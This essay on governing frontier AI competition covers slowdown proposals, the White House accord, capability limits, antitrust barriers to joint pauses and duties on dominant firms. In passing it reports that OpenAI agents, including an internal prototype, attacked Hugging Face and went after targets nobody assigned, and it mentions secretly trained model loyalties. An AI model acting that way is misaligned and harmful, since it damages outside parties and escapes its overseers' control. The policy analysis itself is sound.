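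The most important difference from medicines may be that an AI model can harm outsiders before anyone sells it. An untested drug mainly endangers the people who work with it or volunteer for its trials. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 included an internal prototype, so a rule requiring approval only before sale would not have covered it. *Certified Safe* would therefore require permission before training, mainly because a model could be stolen, but it counts secret use inside a company among the hardest violations to detect. To enforce such a rule, a regulator would need to know who was training large models and what they did with them before applying for approval.

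## Rules that bind several firms or restrain one

Rules that require approval before sale and limits on how fast AI improves can apply to one developer or to many. Such limits could ease the pressure to race without leaving the public dependent on a single company. If one firm comes to dominate, governments could put special duties on it or replace the private competitors with a public project.

### Amodei's plan for a slowdown

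On 12 September 2026, the head of a leading developer asked for limits on the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei wrote that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. But since then, he wrote, AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of agents could go after targets nobody had given them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

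The plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the others.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei accepts that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support.
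- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Evaluators inside each company could also help a joint slowdown last by detecting cheating sooner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown can collapse if rivals are slow to discover cheating.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. But the best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, are only months behind in cybersecurity. American developers would not necessarily lose their whole lead in a slowdown, because they would keep improving their models and their rivals learn partly by imitating them. A two-year slowdown would still be hard to sustain without an agreement with China.

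### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

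1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Amodei, who signed it, said the same day that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion.

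The accord leaves room for later laws but creates no legal duties, so the government can't use it to fine a company that skips an audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may do little to slow the race even if every company complies, because it sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model audits have little effect on the race without one.

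### What a limit would measure

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more specific limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

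They suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model predicts two words, giving the correct ones probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave both words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

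Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Limiting perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. The objection is serious because a developer could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

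Whether a rule caps the ability of AI models or slows its growth also affects competition. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 100 on some test, its rival's scores 90, and both gain 20 points a year, so the rival is six months behind. If a rule stops everyone at 110, the leader gets there in six months and the rival in a year, after which they are level. If the rule instead limits everyone to gaining 10 points a year, the rival stays 10 points behind and its lag doubles to a year.

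A limit on the rate of progress favours the leader, while a limit on the level reached favours companies just behind it. Amodei, whose company leads on several measures, proposed limits on the rate, and OpenAI proposed limits on the level. It may be a coincidence that each proposal favours its proposer's company, and under OpenAI's plan a leader with good safeguards could move on before its rivals caught up. But a government that let either company design the limit would also let it influence who stayed ahead.

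### Letting the leading firms write the rules

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. The company already does the testing it wants governments to require of others. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

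Karpf's most specific criticism is of the evaluators, whom Amodei compares with the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that threat, Karpf expects the relationship to be closer to the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its false accounts. Karpf also predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

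Some of this applies less to a legal requirement, which Amodei also supports. Government could charge all developers to fund evaluators. A team of six at $400,000 each, roughly the pay that Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise for junior staff, would cost $2.4 million a year, which is trivial for this industry. But no public body could match the packages of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that companies offer top engineers. Voluntary access is worth something, because METR has found real errors in Anthropic's reports without any legal power, but Anthropic can end that access.

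Other critics suspect that the companies want protection from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks until the government provides better leadership. Hallas (2026), in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, reports warnings that the safety campaign could sideline American companies that favour open models. A rule could address that objection by covering only models above a level of ability that smaller developers haven't reached, although open models that later reached that level would also have to comply.

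### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them.

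A joint pause looks a lot like a restriction of output, because competitors agree not to develop or sell something. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that safety might not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue whatever the federal government decides.

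How a pause works affects the legal risk. Felstead examines four versions that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed for models that fail a test for dangerous abilities:

| Type of pause | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause together | High, possibly illegal per se |
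| Each developer signs with the same auditor, and one model's failure pauses work at all of them | Uncertain, because the effect resembles a joint restriction |
| The law requires the pause | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Notification, inspection and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but as Felstead points out, they are also evidence that the companies made an agreement. The White House accord doesn't solve this problem, because its signatories follow it voluntarily rather than under a legal order.

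Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit in which the plaintiffs allege that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. The suit was reported nine days after Amodei's essay, which Altman and Elon Musk had publicly welcomed. Praising a rival's proposal is not the same as agreeing to it, however, and the plaintiffs would have to show that an agreement existed.

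### Cooperation that is probably lawful

Developers can probably already cooperate on a good deal of safety work. Felstead, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), considers joint testing, incident reports and jointly built models for safety research unlikely to cause serious legal trouble. Sharing release dates or pricing plans is riskier, because it could help companies avoid competing. A lawyer at Vinson & Elkins also thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the public debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

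The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance owe actual rather than triple damages if they lose. However, the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would protect the design of a shared test for dangerous abilities but not a joint promise to stop work on models that failed it.

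Legal doubt can discourage even lawful cooperation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that this doubt may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. In December 2024, federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines would have done little to help anyway, because their safe harbour covered joint research only if at least three comparable independent efforts remained outside it. A project that included all the leading developers could not have qualified.

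### The exemption that companies want

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. As the headline indicates, the administration saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time.

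A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July 2026 would exempt from antitrust law only the sharing of information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). A 2015 law already protects companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. Extending it to dangerous AI behaviour would help developers warn each other about faults, but wouldn't permit a joint pause.

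Suspicion of a broad exemption is reasonable because a pause can be profitable even if it does nothing for safety. Suppose three developers each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly to avoid losing customers to the other two. If all three wait a year, each can delay the spending and keep its customers. A regulator can't tell from their willingness to wait whether they want to reduce the danger or delay the expense.

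Felstead proposes amending the research act to allow a pause only in response to defined dangers, under a process that is transparent, temporary and open to review. For example, a pause could begin when an independent evaluator found a listed dangerous ability in any member's model, and end after 90 days unless a public agency renewed it. The agency could attend every meeting, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and require each company to show what safety work it had done during the pause. Another suitable safeguard appears in the Law Reform Institute's draft bill on sharing information about AI risks, which would let federal authorities ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct even where the exemption applied.

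*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One expert noted the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Guidance would be quicker than a new law, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so companies might still hesitate to commit to a pause. A limit set by law would avoid this problem, and Felstead considers it the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon.

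### Duties on a dominant firm

A limit that applies to several firms does little for customers who have only one supplier. Competition authorities can punish a dominant firm after it abuses its position, but Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that rules set in advance would probably work better for AI. They also doubt that open models can fully replace other kinds of competition.

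A duty not to discriminate would protect companies that build on the dominant firm's model and compete with its products. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) explain that the firm could hurt these companies by answering their requests more slowly or withholding features, even without raising its prices. They propose requiring the firm to give similar customers equal terms, serve them as well as it serves its own products, and keep records of how its models choose between tools.

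An auditor could time similar requests from outside the firm to check whether its model responds faster to the firm's own products than to competitors'. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating any gap above about 15% that lasts a week without a documented reason. If the slowest 5% of requests took at least 2.0 seconds through the firm's own coding tool and at least 2.4 seconds through a competitor's, the gap would be 20%. The auditor would have to allow for harmless causes, such as the firm's own software running in the same building as the model.

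Equal treatment could conflict with a careful release like Claude Mythos Preview's, which went to selected partners first. Besanson and Celani allow differences that reflect real risks, so the firm could still limit a dangerous model to security teams it had vetted, but it couldn't reject a suitable team for working at a competitor. However, the firm would know more about the risk than the auditor and could present a commercial restriction as a safety measure. American courts are also reluctant to make companies deal with their rivals, whereas the EU already places fairness duties on the large platforms it designates as gatekeepers.

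Data portability would let customers take their stored conversations, instructions and files to another supplier in a usable form, but it would remove only part of the cost of switching. For the insurance company with one supplier in the earlier example, tests and connections to other systems made up $210,000 of the $300,000 switching cost, and portability would save little of that. A standard interface that halved the cost of the connections would reduce the total to $240,000. Neither measure would help if no other model were good enough.

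Price regulation can stop a dominant firm from overcharging, but it may give the firm a reason to neglect safety. Suppose a regulator caps the price at $10 for an amount of output that costs $8 to supply, including $1 for monitoring misuse. If the firm drops the monitoring, its profit rises from $2 to $3, and its customers have no competitor to switch to. The regulator would therefore need to set a separate safety standard, and to raise the cap whenever it made that standard more expensive to meet.

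Utilities usually also have to serve anyone who pays. A similar duty in AI would stop a dominant firm from cutting off a customer with a few days' notice, as Anthropic did to Windsurf. But an AI developer must be able to refuse someone who wants help with a weapon, and a duty to supply every lawful use would have forced Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's demands. Any exceptions would need to be clear enough that the firm couldn't use them against competitors.

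Separating businesses would remove the conflict of interest. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests barring companies that build foundation models (large, general-purpose models) from related markets, and barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. A dominant developer without a coding tool would have no reason to cut off companies like Windsurf from its models. Independent platforms would also remain free to report attacks by its agents, as Hugging Face did. But separation would not reduce the firm's lead in models, and a developer that sold no products of its own might learn about failures more slowly. Splitting up the model business would create real rivals, but it would also start a new race among them.

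### Cotra's duties to sell and to obey the law

Utility-style duties are designed for a dominant firm that sells its best product. Cotra worries that a company could keep its strongest AI to itself, and would require it to offer outsiders any model it uses internally. Governments, auditors and competitors could then defend themselves with AI as capable as the company's own. Outsiders could also test the model and learn more of what the company knows about it.

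A company could evade this duty by charging an enormous price or by running a million copies itself while selling access to ten, so the rule would need limits on both. The duty could also make a dangerous model more widely available. OpenAI's prototype could break into other companies' systems, and a strict duty to sell would have forced OpenAI either to offer it to strangers or not to use it at all. An exception for testing seems necessary, but much of what a developer does with a new model could pass as testing. Regulators could limit sales to approved buyers, though that would give up part of the protection Cotra wants.

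Cotra would also require companies to train their models to obey the law over the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including a chief executive, to secretly train in a different loyalty. A police force could then use a private company's AI without taking orders from the company. This works only if the law is clear, but laws differ between countries and may not yet cover what an AI system can do. It also offers little protection against a government that changes the law to suit itself.

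Cotra acknowledges that somebody outside the company must verify compliance with both duties. An inspector can see which models employees are using, but would find it much harder to detect a loyalty that affects a model's behavior only in rare circumstances. The duty to sell is therefore easier to enforce than the duty to train models to obey the law.

### A single Western project

Governments could also end competition between developers by combining them. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The following month Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, considered the effects of combining Western efforts in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*

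Their clearest argument for a merger is that Western developers would stop racing each other. The effect on the race with China is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used computing power equivalent to about 4.5 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, 2.6 times as much as OpenAI alone. Pooling even part of this could lengthen the West's lead and give safety researchers more time. But a large public project might be slower than competing companies, and China might see it as a threat and speed up its own work.

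The security case for merging developers into one project is also mixed. A government could protect a single project with resources that no company has, and there would be fewer places to steal from. If three developers each had an independent 10% chance of having their best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 27% (1 − 0.9³), compared with 10% for a single project with the same protection. But a single project would be a more attractive target, and if that tripled its risk to 30%, the merger would have made theft more likely. A thief would also get the combined work of all three developers.

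The main argument against merging AI developers into a single project is that it would concentrate power. When there are several developers, the government and rival companies can each resist one that tries to misuse its AI. The leaders of a single project would face no domestic rival with comparable AI, and if the project belonged to the government, the government would be inspecting itself. Courts, elected representatives and independent evaluators could still restrain the project somewhat if the law gave them access from the start. Hadshar and Davidson considered the overall effect of a merger very uncertain, and recommended working on safeguards that would be useful whether there is one project or several.

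Companies could begin a merger themselves. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. The charter doesn't define such a project, and Felstead warns that carrying out the promise might be an illegal agreement to restrict output.

### How the designs compare

The table gives the likely effects of each design, assuming that a government enforces the ones that depend on law:

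| Design | Racing | Oversight | Customer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord with audits | Little change | More outside checks, but companies can withdraw | Unchanged |
| Supervised joint pause | Slower if members detect cheating early | An agency has to watch for collusion | Several suppliers, but new models arrive later |
| Legal limit on capability | Much slower among the companies it covers | Needs a reliable measure and inspectors | Several suppliers, but new models arrive later |
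| Equal treatment and data portability | Little change | Auditors can compare how the firm treats its customers | Easier to switch, if a good enough model exists |
| Price and service regulation | Little change | The regulator relies on the firm for information about costs | Fairer terms from the same supplier |
| Separation of businesses | Little change in model development | Independent companies can report problems | More products built on the same model |
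| Duty to sell internal models | May spread dangerous abilities sooner | Outsiders can test the strongest models | Access to the best model |
| Single public project | Ends at home, uncertain abroad | One project to inspect, perhaps by its owner | One supplier |

The designs also differ in how easily a government could reverse them. It could lift a limit or let an exemption expire within months. To undo a merger, it would have to divide staff, computers and models among new companies, and the people running the only frontier project would be well placed to prevent the breakup.
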